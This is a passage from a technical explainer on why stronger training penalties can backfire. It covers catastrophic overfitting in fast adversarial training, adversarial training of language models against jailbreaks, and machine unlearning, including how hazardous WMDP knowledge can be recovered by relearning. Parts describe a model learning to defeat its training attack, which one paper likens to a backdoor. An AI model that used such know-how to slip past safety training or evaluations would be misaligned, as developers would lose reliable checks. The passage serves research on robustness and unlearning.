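A developer can strengthen this training by raising ε, by lengthening the attack's steps, or by putting more weight on the attacked inputs. Only the weight is a penalty strength in the sense of λ. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) keeps the settings apart in an experiment on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model minimised

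(1 − w) × ordinary loss + w × loss under attack

with w at 0.2 or 0.5, and the size of the attack varied separately. Dividing the sum by 1 − w does not move its minimum, and it gives the familiar L + λP, with λ at 0.25 or 1.

Changing ε or the step size changes P itself, so the guarantee for perfect training applies only to changes in the weight. Even when only the weight changes, the guarantee covers just the loss under the training attack, whereas robust accuracy depends on the strongest attack that testers can find.

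### How a model defeats a one-step attack

Take a single image and follow the loss along the direction in which FGSM pushes it. In this invented example, ε is eight levels:

| Change per pixel | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss early in training | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Loss after the collapse | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Early in training, the loss rises steadily with the size of the perturbation, so FGSM's full step of 8 lands on the worst point, and training lowers the loss there. The model can lower it by becoming robust across the whole range, or by bending the loss so sharply that it is low at 8 and high in between. In the second case, FGSM jumps over the peak and finds a loss of only 0.1, while PGD, with steps of 2, climbs to the peak and finds 3.0. The training penalty has fallen by more than 90%, but the worst-case loss has more than doubled. The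 model has evaded the training attack, and models can defeat learned detectors in a similar way.

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255 with a one-step attack that starts from a random point within the limit, and varied its step size from 1/255 to 16/255 with three seeds each. Robust accuracy rose until the step size reached 10/255, but was 0% above 11/255. Ordinary accuracy was 83.81% at a step size of 10/255 and 86.05% at 16/255, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have preferred the model with 0% robust accuracy.

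Later the same year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse during training. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, which compares the slope of the loss at an image with the slope at a random point nearby. It is 1 when the slopes have the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass, which fits the sharp bend in the table above.

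The same pair trained models at different values of ε and tested each at the ε it had trained on. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. Adding a random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. A larger ε makes the test harder, which can explain some decline but not a fall to zero, because training with ten-step PGD still gave 33.24% at 16/255.

In one of their comparisons, a weaker training attack produced a more robust model on the same test. They tested every model against attacks that moved each pixel by eight levels (8/255), averaged the results over five seeds and stopped every training run before it collapsed. Training with eight-level attacks gave 36.35% robust accuracy, and training with seven-level attacks gave 45.35%.

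### Why the step size matters

Wong and colleagues suspected that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every pixel in a ten-step PGD attack to move by exactly +ε or −ε, which removes the intermediate values. Robust accuracy hardly changed (50.64% against 50.48%). They argued that a random start helps because it shortens the change on average, and a short step is less likely to jump over a bend. If s is the step size divided by ε, they showed that the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel is

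ε × √(1/3 + s²/2 − s³/6)

With ε = 8/255, training collapsed at step sizes of both 10/255 and 16/255. At 10/255, s is 1.25 and the typical change is about 7.1 levels. At 16/255, s is 2 and the formula gives the full eight levels, the same as FGSM without a random start.

The length of the changes is probably not the whole explanation. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) stopped clipping the one-step attack to the permitted range. Clipping can only shorten a change, so removing it should have made matters worse if length were the only cause. But robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training worked up to 11/255 rather than 8/255. They also found that training can make a one-step attack ineffective in more than one way. After a collapse under FGSM, small changes fooled the model more effectively than large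 ones. With a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool, this did not happen, and the attack's changes became negligibly small.

The collapse can also happen in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image. One filter had become a type of edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

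### Remedies since 2020

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment, which directly discourages the bend. At ε = 16/255, it raised the robust accuracy of one-step training from 0% to 28.88% but made training about three times slower.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, GradAlign has since proved slower and less robust than the multi-step training it was meant to replace. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods on the same networks with three seeds each, and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. GradAlign took 35,944 seconds to train and reached 17.87% robust accuracy, while multi-step training with averaged weights took 28,573 seconds and reached 19.77%. The best one-step method on that dataset, LIET, which removes label information during training, reached 19.88% in 11,463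 seconds.

One-step training can now match multi-step training, but not every remedy is reliable. NuAT, which penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images, scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10, almost level with the best multi-step result, but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet. Another method, ELLE, had a standard deviation of 25 points between seeds on CIFAR-10, so one successful run gives little assurance that the next will not collapse.

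Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* that even successful runs sometimes collapse but recover within a few batches, so evaluating once per pass through the data misses the collapse. When they trained for longer with 25 different seeds, every run collapsed before the 70th pass. A few batches of PGD training restored robustness, which suggests that a collapsed model is still close to a robust one.

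In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) explains why such a model nevertheless fails to recover on its own. Pan measured models at points along the straight line between a collapsed model's parameters and their running average, which had remained robust. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Training therefore does almost nothing to move the parameters back towards the robust average, however far they drift.

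Pan's remedy resets the parameters to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, while none of four collapsed with them, and robust accuracy with resets averaged 50.45%. Pan points out that four clean runs are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the timing of the reset. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, a run that the reset had saved ended at 7.94%, because the average had also started to deteriorate by then. The method doesn't rescue plain FGSM training either, where the average drifts along with the parameters.

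In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the collapsed model has learned to rely on a pattern in δ that reveals the correct label, much as a model with a backdoor responds to a hidden trigger. δ can carry such a pattern because FGSM uses the correct label to compute it. One collapsed model classified 76.62% of images correctly under the one-step attack but none under PGD. Further training on unaltered images helped only temporarily.

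In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on the fixed step size. They attacked a collapsed model with FGSM at different strengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply for changes of two levels but stayed high for changes of six, so it had learned to withstand particular sizes of change. Their method draws step sizes at random and shortens them when the loss starts to curve. They also offer a warning signal that requires almost no extra computation, because it compares two slopes that training already computes. In one run, the signal began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

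These explanations are compatible, since a model could learn the shortcut that Zhao and colleagues describe by drifting along Pan's flat path. They help developers detect a collapse and recover from it, but none gives a general rule for the step size at which collapse begins.

### Sweeps of the weight itself

None of the results above is a reversal in λ, but Pan's experiments include something closer. The method uses a NuAT-style penalty on differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, and Pan varied its weight on CIFAR-100:

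| Weight (λ) | Robust accuracy | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 22.4% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 26.6% | 4 |
| 1.25 | 27.2% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 27.1% | 1 |
| 2.0 | 25.5% | 1 |
| 4.0 | 11.2% | 1 |

Pan describes the curve as an inverted U, but the single run at λ = 0.5 did worse than the runs without the penalty. That dip may be noise. Pan also tuned the weight on a second penalty, so the rows may differ in more than λ. The fall to 11.2% at the highest λ is much larger than the variation between seeds at λ = 1.25, where four runs differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

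Even so, one run is not enough to tell how often a weight of 4.0 fails. On CIFAR-10, the same weight gave Pan's best results in runs that didn't collapse, but half the runs without resets did collapse. NuAT scored poorly on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with three seeds each, which makes it more likely that weighting this kind of penalty heavily does harm on harder datasets. The cause is less clear. The model may be evading the one-step attack, or the penalty may be so heavy that the model cannot learn to tell the classes apart.

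Robust accuracy has a much gentler peak as GradAlign's weight, λ, varies. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that some or all of the runs collapsed when λ was small. Robust accuracy was highest at λ = 2 and fell slowly above that, a decline they attribute to too much regularisation. It stayed at 26% or more for λ between 0.25 and 4. With three seeds per setting, the collapse at low λ is much better established than the decline at high λ.

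TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, penalises the difference between a model's outputs on an image and on a version altered by a multi-step attack. In their CIFAR-10 sweep, increasing the weight on this penalty raised robust accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy, the usual trade-off, with no reversal over the range they tried. (They write the weight as 1/λ, so a larger λ means a weaker penalty.) The contrast with Pan's sweep fits the idea that a one-step attack is easier to evade, but it is only weak evidence because the two studies also differ in their penalties and in the range of weights.

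### What remains when the attack is strong

Extra attack steps reduce the risk of collapse but don't eliminate it. With two-step PGD at ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an average robust accuracy of 9.92% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so some runs must have kept their robustness while others lost it. Adding GradAlign raised the average to 29.80%, close to the 33.24% from ten-step PGD.

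A large ε can also stop a model from learning anything. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, could produce a constant classifier, which gives the same answer for every image. No attack can change that answer, but the model is almost useless, like the reinforcement learner that avoids penalties by standing still. For most methods, they prevented this by raising ε gradually from zero over the first five passes through the training data. Even then, one fast method produced a constant classifier in all five runs at ε = 12/255, with a robust accuracy of 18.50%, while ten-step PGD reached 38.32% on the same task. Since better solutions existed, the optimiser probably failed to find them. This differs from the step-size instability of a heavy fixed penalty, because training can be stable while the model remains a constant classifier.

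At still larger ε, the task becomes too hard. One-step training with GradAlign on CIFAR-10 showed no sudden collapse at ε = 32/255, where the attacker can move each pixel by an eighth of its range. But robust accuracy was only 12.93%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and ordinary accuracy was down to 23.07%.

Training for longer can also reduce robustness. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images gradually declines as adversarial training continues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion distinguish this from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse that leaves the model vulnerable on both training images and new ones. In robust overfitting, the model loses robustness only on new images. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, which supports treating them as separate problems.

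*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) nevertheless proposes a link between the two kinds of overfitting. In both, the model appears to lose internal features that are useful for recognising several classes, and the loss appears almost complete after a sudden collapse. This would be a case of representational damage. The features disappear along with robustness, but it remains unclear whether their loss causes the decline.

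Robust overfitting also complicates sweeps. If one setting makes a model overfit sooner than another, comparing the final models mixes the effect of the setting with the effect of training for too long. Saving each model at its best point on held-out data, as Pan and Yao do for every method, largely avoids this problem.

Certified training replaces the attack with a mathematical upper bound on the loss under any permitted change. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2021 that training with simple interval arithmetic, which gives loose bounds, often led to stronger guarantees than training with several tighter methods, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case. They attributed this to optimisation, because tighter bounds can make the training loss jump or change sharply with small changes in the parameters, which makes it harder to lower by gradient descent. Stefan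 Balauca and colleagues supported this explanation in 2024 by smoothing the loss, after which tighter bounds did better in many settings. A tighter bound is a smaller penalty, so the paradox concerns the penalty's accuracy rather than its size.

### Language models

When developers train language models against attacks, they usually apply the attack to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, because words can't be changed by small continuous amounts. The attacks that matter in practice are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make the model answer harmful requests. The training penalty and the safety metric therefore involve different kinds of attack, so a stronger penalty could make the metric worse even when the training attack is strong.

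The available sweeps do not show stronger attacks in training destroying robustness. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) used a multi-step attack on the internal layers of Qwen3-8B and varied the permitted size of the change. The success rate of attacks fell steadily as this limit rose, with diminishing returns beyond 1. The method worked best when the change was applied in the middle layers.

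But training against stronger attacks can make a model much less useful. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with seven limits, between 0 and 0.1, on how much the attack could change the input representation. With the standard method, the quality of Vicuna-7B's answers fell rapidly as the limit rose. A variant with an extra term in the training objective avoided such a rapid decline while keeping a similar resistance to jailbreaks, and at limits above 0.02 it was more resistant in most cases. A developer who sees usefulness collapse at a high limit may therefore do better to change the training method than to weaken the attack.

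## Why can unlearning harder leave the data easier to detect or recover?

Unlearning can go too far, unlike reducing a robot's collisions or making a classifier robust to tiny changes in an image. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that part of its training data no longer influences it, without retraining from scratch. Developers might use it when someone demands the deletion of personal data under a law such as the EU's GDPR, or when a model has learned dangerous information. They aim to remove the influence of one part of the data, called the forget set, while keeping the influence of another, called the retain set. The usual standard is a model retrained without the forget set. A perfectly unlearned model would behave like the retrained one on every input, including the forgotten data.

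Many methods minimise

retain loss − λ × forget loss

which has the familiar form L + λP if P is the forget loss with its sign reversed. The penalty falls as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The notation can mislead, however. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, put λ on the retain loss, so in their formulas a larger λ means gentler forgetting.

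### Forgetting too much leaves a trace

Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.0 on examples it has never seen and 0.5 on the forget set. A developer tries several penalty strengths and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| λ | Average loss on the forget set | Distance from 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The penalty improves all the way down the table, but the distance from the standard shrinks and then grows to more than twice its original size. This overshoot matters because of membership inference, in which someone who holds a record tries to work out whether a model was trained on it. They can tell from an unusually low loss at λ = 0 and from an unusually high loss at λ = 4. A privacy test that looks only for low losses would miss the second signal and easily pass the last model.

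Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, measured an overshoot against retrained models. They deleted half the training photographs of couches from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. A model retrained without them still recognised 47.4% of the deleted couches, because it had learned what couches look like from the other half. The target accuracy for unlearning on the deleted photographs, the forget set, was therefore 47.4%, not zero.

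Their own method trains a small "teacher" network on some of the retained images, uses it to label the deleted ones, and trains the main model towards those labels. A teacher trained on images similar to the deleted couches worked well. Teachers trained on random or dissimilar images almost never recognised a couch, and the main model then forgot far too much:

| Model | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches |
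|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (the standard) | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Further training on retained data only | 79.0% | 95.2% | 58.6% |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% |
| Teacher trained on similar images | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| Teacher trained on random images | 20.0% | 97.6% | 37.6% |
| Teacher trained on dissimilar images | 15.9% | 96.2% | 37.8% |

On the deleted couches, accuracy in the last row is 31.5 points below the standard, while further training on retained data leaves it almost as far above. A leaderboard that ranked methods by low accuracy on deleted data would put the last row's method first. These rows differ in method rather than in λ, so they show that overshoot of this size can happen, but not at what strength it begins.

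When the target is dangerous knowledge, people usually care more about whether the model can still help with a weapon than whether it once read a particular virology paper. Researchers often test this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. A score well below that would be another kind of overshoot, since a model that reliably avoids the right answer must still be able to identify it. Once accuracy is near 25%, the main concern is whether the knowledge can be recovered.

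### Scores that count excessive forgetting

In 2023, Meghdad Kurmanji and colleagues built a correction for overshoot into SCRUB, a method that trains a copy of a model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. By the end of training, the error on the forget set can be conspicuously high. This is fine for removing a bias or wrong labels, but it is a problem for privacy, so they added a rewind step for that use. They save a copy of the model after each pass through the data and, at the end, measure the final model's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set. They then go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. If the held-out error is 30% and the saved copies have forget-set errors of 5%, 20%, 33% and 60%, they choose the copy with 33%.

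The rewind is practical because it needs no retrained model, but it takes its reference from the final model. In the couch experiment, gradient ascent cut accuracy on new couches to 31.0%, whereas a retrained model would have scored 49.6%. With that much damage, the reference error would be 69% rather than about 50%, and the rewind would stop too late. Even when the average error matches, individual records can still stand out.

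TOFU, a benchmark that Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, directly compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. It consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learns them in a short round of extra training, so training another model without the authors in the forget set takes little compute. For each question, the evaluator computes a truth ratio, which divides the model's average probability for several wrong answers by its probability for a correct one. A statistical test then compares the two models' ratios. The test's p-value, called forget quality, is high when the two sets of ratios are similar.

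Forget quality falls when a model gives the correct answer too much probability, because it retains what it learned about an author, or too little, because unlearning has overshot. The ratios are too low in the first case and too high in the second, but the score alone doesn't show which has happened. A developer who sees the score fall during a sweep therefore has to look at the ratios before deciding whether to raise or lower λ.

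MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books by Weijia Shi, Jaechan Lee and colleagues, has a privacy score with a sign. It uses a membership test to compare forgotten passages with passages the model never saw, and summarises the result as an AUC, which here is the probability that a random forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. The score is

(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

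If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5, a model that still remembers the passages might have an AUC of 0.05 and a score of −90%. A model that has overshot might have an AUC of 0.95 and a score of +90%. The ideal score is zero. In a sweep of λ, more forgetting starts to make the data easier to detect when the score crosses zero.

### Why gradient ascent collapses a model

The simplest way to unlearn is gradient ascent, which changes the parameters in whatever direction raises the loss on the forget set. The problem is that the forgetting term has no lower bound, because the model's predictions on the forget set can always get worse. The retain term, by contrast, reaches its minimum when the model predicts the retain set perfectly.

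A model with one parameter shows what follows. Suppose the retain loss is 2θ² and the forget loss is ½(θ − 1)². Training on both gives θ = 0.2 and a forget loss of 0.32. Retraining without the forget set gives θ = 0 and a forget loss of 0.5. Minimising retain loss − λ × forget loss exactly gives:

| λ | θ | Forget loss | Distance from the retrained model's 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
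| 1 | −0.33 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 or more | No minimum | No limit | No limit |

As λ increases to 3, the penalty falls, as the theorem for perfect training requires, but the model moves steadily further from the standard. From λ = 4, the theorem doesn't apply, because the objective has no minimum and training can keep lowering it indefinitely.

The best setting in this example is λ = 0, since minimising the retain loss perfectly is equivalent to retraining, but real optimisers don't reach that minimum. A large network usually fits its retain set almost perfectly already, so the slope of the retain loss is close to zero and further training on it hardly changes the model. That is probably why training on the retain loss alone left accuracy on the deleted couches at 79.0%. The forgetting term provides the larger change needed, but the best λ depends on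 when training stops, so a value that works well after 100 steps may overshoot after 500.

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, study the threshold in a more general setting. They give the forget set a weight α and the retain set a weight 1 − α, so α/(1 − α) plays the part of λ. Close to the original solution, and leaving aside the noise from random batches, each training step multiplies the model's distance from that solution along a given direction by

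1 − η[(1 − α)a − αb]

where η is the step size and a and b are the curvatures of the retain and forget losses. With the curvatures from the example above, a = 4 and b = 1, the model slides back to where it started if α is below 0.8 (provided the steps aren't too large) and drifts away ever faster if α is above 0.8. That is the same threshold as λ = 4. In this approximation, a slightly heavier weight on forgetting can turn a model that forgets nothing into one that runs away.

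Chang and Khanna's threshold predicts when a model will escape the old solution, but not whether the resulting model will be good. They treat staying near the old solution as failed unlearning and escaping from it as success, but a wrecked model has escaped too. The threshold also depends on the data. If the retain and forget sets share many directions, descent on one and ascent on the other largely cancel, so the model moves only when forgetting is weighted more heavily. Any movement then disturbs directions that the retain set needs.

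The losses that classifiers and language models normally use make gradient ascent worse. If a model gives the correct answer probability p, the slope of its loss with respect to that answer's raw score has size 1 − p. In ordinary training p approaches 1, so the slope shrinks and training settles down. Gradient ascent lowers p instead, so the slope grows from 0.01 at p = 0.99 to 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it stays close to 1 however much further p falls.

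Dolgova and Stich show that in a linear model with squared loss, the error on a forgotten example grows exponentially. Each step multiplies the error by 1 + 2η‖x‖², where η is the step size and x is the list of numbers that represents the example. If that factor is 1.1, the error is about 117 times its original size after 50 steps.

In 2024, Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow the collapse. NPO follows the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies each example's push by

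2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

where r is the probability that the model now gives the forgotten text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The constant β sets how soon the brake comes on, and is not the penalty strength. At the start r = 1, so the push is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, it falls to 18% of that once the text has become ten billion times less likely, and to 2% at 10²⁰ times. Those factors are less extreme than they look, since the probability of a long passage is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of words. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift away in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, and in proportion to the number of steps itself under gradient ascent.

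So NPO slows the drift but does not set a stopping point. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) reports how much each method raised perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average loss per word or word fragment. On the forget texts, NPO multiplied the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B by about 10³¹ and gradient ascent by about 10⁷². On general text, NPO multiplied it by only 1.1 and gradient ascent by about a thousand. This fits the theory, but the difference can't all be attributed to NPO's slower drift, because the weight on preserving the retain set was 50 for NPO and 1 for gradient ascent in these runs.

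Training on random labels also gives the loss a floor, because a model can fit random labels only so well. But the target is still wrong. Dolgova and Stich prove that in a simple two-class model, running this method to the end leads on average to a model that gives the two classes even odds on every example, while a retrained model would be far more confident about most examples. Developers usually stop long before that point, so the method's success depends on when they stop as well as on its objective.

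### Harm to neighbouring knowledge

In the couch experiment, gradient ascent removed too little of the deleted couches' influence, leaving accuracy on them at 68.6%, compared with 47.4% after retraining. It also severely reduced accuracy on the couches it was meant to keep, to 66.6% instead of 99.7%. It seems to have affected the two groups similarly. Stronger unlearning would have brought accuracy on the deleted couches closer to 47.4%, but would probably have lowered accuracy on the retained ones too. A developer who looked only at the whole retain set would have missed the damage to the retained couches, since overall accuracy was still 98.6%.

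Dolgova and Stich call this localised collateral forgetting. In their linear model, the extra loss that gradient ascent causes on a retained example is proportional to the square of its overlap with the forgotten one. An example with an overlap of 0.8 has 16 times the extra loss of one with an overlap of 0.2. They saw a similar pattern after removing the digit 9 from handwritten digits: accuracy fell most on the digits that the network represented most like a 9. Training on the retain set at the same time helps, but the benefit does not fully extend to new examples. For a linear classifier trained this way with random labels, they prove that it restores agreement with the retrained model on the retained examples, while predictions on new examples close to the forget set can still be wrong.

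TRIAGE, the September 2026 framework from Ataee and Triantafillou, looks for similar harm inside language models. It measures how strongly a model's loss on a text responds to small changes in each parameter, before and after unlearning, and reports the size of the difference. It does this for the forget texts, for neighbouring texts on related but harmless subjects, and for general text. Applied to 12 methods, four models and three benchmarks, it sorts the results into four classes. The examples are from Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP:

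| Class | What changed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Almost nothing on any text | RSV, Obliviate |
| Partially localised | The forget texts more than their neighbours | RMU |
| Collateral dominant | The neighbours at least as much as the forget texts | Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO |
| Globally destructive | General text at least three-quarters as much as the more affected of the other two | Gradient ascent, LoKU+FILA |

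Of the 12 methods tested on this model, only RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text, changed its target more than the neighbours, and the difference was small (7.05% on the forget texts and 6.04% on the neighbours). A method's precision may depend on the kind of data. NPO changed the neighbours twice as much as the target here, but on a benchmark built from books it changed the forget texts by 13.29% and the neighbours by only 0.03%. The model had learned the books in a short round of extra training, whereas it learned biology throughout its original training, so that knowledge is probably much more entangled.

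An internal change is not always harmful. DPO, which trains a model to prefer other answers, produced a 17.82% internal change on neighbouring texts, but accuracy on neighbouring questions fell by only 6.6%. Across the 12 methods, the internal measure of selectivity was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy-based measure (r = −0.13). TRIAGE can therefore help identify models that need more testing, but it can't show on its own that unlearning has harmed them.

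The same settings can fall into different classes on different models, so one developer's penalty strength may be useless to another. With the same settings, RMU did almost nothing to Qwen3-32B, was partially localised on two Llama models, and was collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent cut Zephyr's accuracy on general questions from 60.4% to 26.3% but left Qwen's at about 81%.

On Qwen, gradient ascent multiplied the perplexity of the forget texts by about 10⁷³, yet accuracy on the hazardous biology questions rose from 81.5% to 82.8%. This could mean that the training penalty improved enormously while the behaviour it stands for barely changed. A fault in the evaluation may be a better explanation, because most of the edited Qwen models also scored slightly higher than the original on general questions, and it is hard to see why unlearning would do that.

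### What relearning brings back

An evaluator can test how deep forgetting goes by giving the unlearned model a little more training on the removed material and measuring how much returns. If accuracy jumps back, the first round of training probably suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. Ataee and Triantafillou gave every model the same small amount of relearning. The results for biology on Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 69.8%, were:

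| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | Points regained | General accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 41.8 | 61.4% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 36.5 | 64.7% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 19.5 | 60.8% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 16.5 | 62.9% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 5.7 | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 0.0 | 26.8% |

Excluding gradient ascent, the methods that reduced accuracy most before relearning also regained the most accuracy afterward. The table doesn't support the conclusion that stronger forgetting makes knowledge easier to recover, because the first five models all returned to within about a point of the original accuracy, so those that had forgotten the most had the most to regain. Adaptive-RMU, which forgot the most of the five, ended slightly lower than the rest. The test does show that forgetting was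 shallow in all five models, and that accuracy straight after unlearning was a poor guide to what a determined person could recover from them.

Relearning failed completely on the model unlearned with gradient ascent because unlearning had damaged the model's representations. Its general accuracy had dropped to 26.8%, close to guessing. It got 314 of 1,273 biology questions right, exactly as many as a model trained with a related method that also does gradient descent on the retain set, and the two tied on the cybersecurity questions as well. Both models were probably giving the same letter every time, like the constant classifiers that adversarial training can produce. An evaluator who looked only at hazardous questions would mistake this damage for secure removal.

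Hazardous knowledge can be recovered even after unlearning has ruined a model's general abilities. Gradient ascent left Zephyr-7B with general accuracy of 26.3% and an average of 24.5% on the hazardous questions. Relearning then raised the hazardous average by 16.5 points, to about 41%, compared with 54.6% in the original model. That small amount of extra training is unlikely to have taught the model so many answers from scratch. More likely, much of the knowledge had survived in a model too damaged to use it, and relearning repaired some of the damage. The related method that tied with gradient ascent on Llama was just as destructive on Zephyr, but relearning raised the hazardous average by only 0.3 points, so collapse doesn't reliably predict how much knowledge will return. Both results come from a single strength of relearning, and stronger relearning might have recovered more.

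These comparisons all use one setting per method. A direct test for a reversal would sweep λ and run the same membership or relearning test on every model. Comparing methods at matched levels of forgetting would also help separate how durable the forgetting is from how much the model forgot.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, come closer to a sweep, although they vary how much of the model an edit may change rather than how hard it pushes. Their method, LOCUS, first finds the parts of a model that matter most for a hazardous skill and then edits only those, while avoiding directions that matter for other tasks. On Qwen3-8B, they widened the edit in steps:

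| Share of parameters open to editing | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Usefulness retained |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 53.7% | not given |
| 1% | 41.2% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 91.8% |

Forgetting never reverses here as the edit gets larger. Going from 1% to 5% increased forgetting by 2.4 points but reduced usefulness by 4.3 points, which is a poor but ordinary trade-off. Removing more directions from the model's internal representation followed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling from about 52.4% with one direction to 41.0% with eight, then hardly changing. The hazardous skill also came back more slowly under relearning than with the comparison methods, although enough further training could still partly restore it. On this evidence, targeting an edit carefully makes it more durable than enlarging it does.

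### Repeated requests

Deletion requests keep arriving, so a company may have to unlearn from the same model dozens of times. In August 2026, Shi and colleagues reported that this can make a model gradually lose its ability to forget, which they call plasticity collapse. They tested five unlearning methods on image classifiers over long series of requests, each to remove either a random 1% of the training images or a whole class.

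With random deletions on Tiny-ImageNet, all five methods forgot less effectively as requests accumulated. On average, accuracy on the last forget set was about 33.2% higher than when the same methods handled a single request. When the requests were to delete whole classes, three methods weakened in the same way. The other two, random labelling and SalUn, a variant that changes only the most relevant parameters, kept forgetting new classes fairly well, but the model recovered many earlier ones. Under SalUn, the model forgot and later recovered most of the classes between the 35th and 60th requests, without seeing those images again.

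Their explanation starts from the same runaway growth as in gradient ascent. If successive forget sets share a direction in parameter space, and forgetting outweighs retention along it, each request multiplies the model's displacement in that direction by at least some factor 1 + ρ. With ρ = 0.05, sixty requests multiply it by almost 19. For the model to stay usable, training must either stop moving it along the shared direction, which weakens new forgetting, or move it back, which undoes some of the earlier forgetting.

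The measurements fit this account, since updates shrank as requests accumulated and a falling share of each one lay along the main shared direction. The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest updates dominate the estimate of that direction. If the largest updates came early, the smaller ones that followed might line up with it less well anyway. Old classes may also have returned under random labelling and SalUn for a simpler reason. Both methods give forgotten images random labels, and if those labels can include classes deleted earlier, training encourages the model to use those classes again.

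Shi and colleagues overstate the effect by calling it universal. On CIFAR-100, they set aside cases where a method forgot almost nothing even at the first request, or damaged the model so badly that the theory did not apply. They also treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better, without comparing it with a retrained model's. After a random 1% deletion, a retrained model would still classify many of the deleted images correctly, so some of the apparent weakening could be accuracy returning towards that level after unlearning had pushed it too low.

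The theory also predicts that using a larger λ at every request should make the runaway growth start sooner. This growth occurs only if the forgetting term outweighs the retain term along the shared direction, and a larger weight on forgetting makes that more likely. The experiments varied the number of requests rather than the weight, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

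## Why can training a model to refuse make it refuse less?

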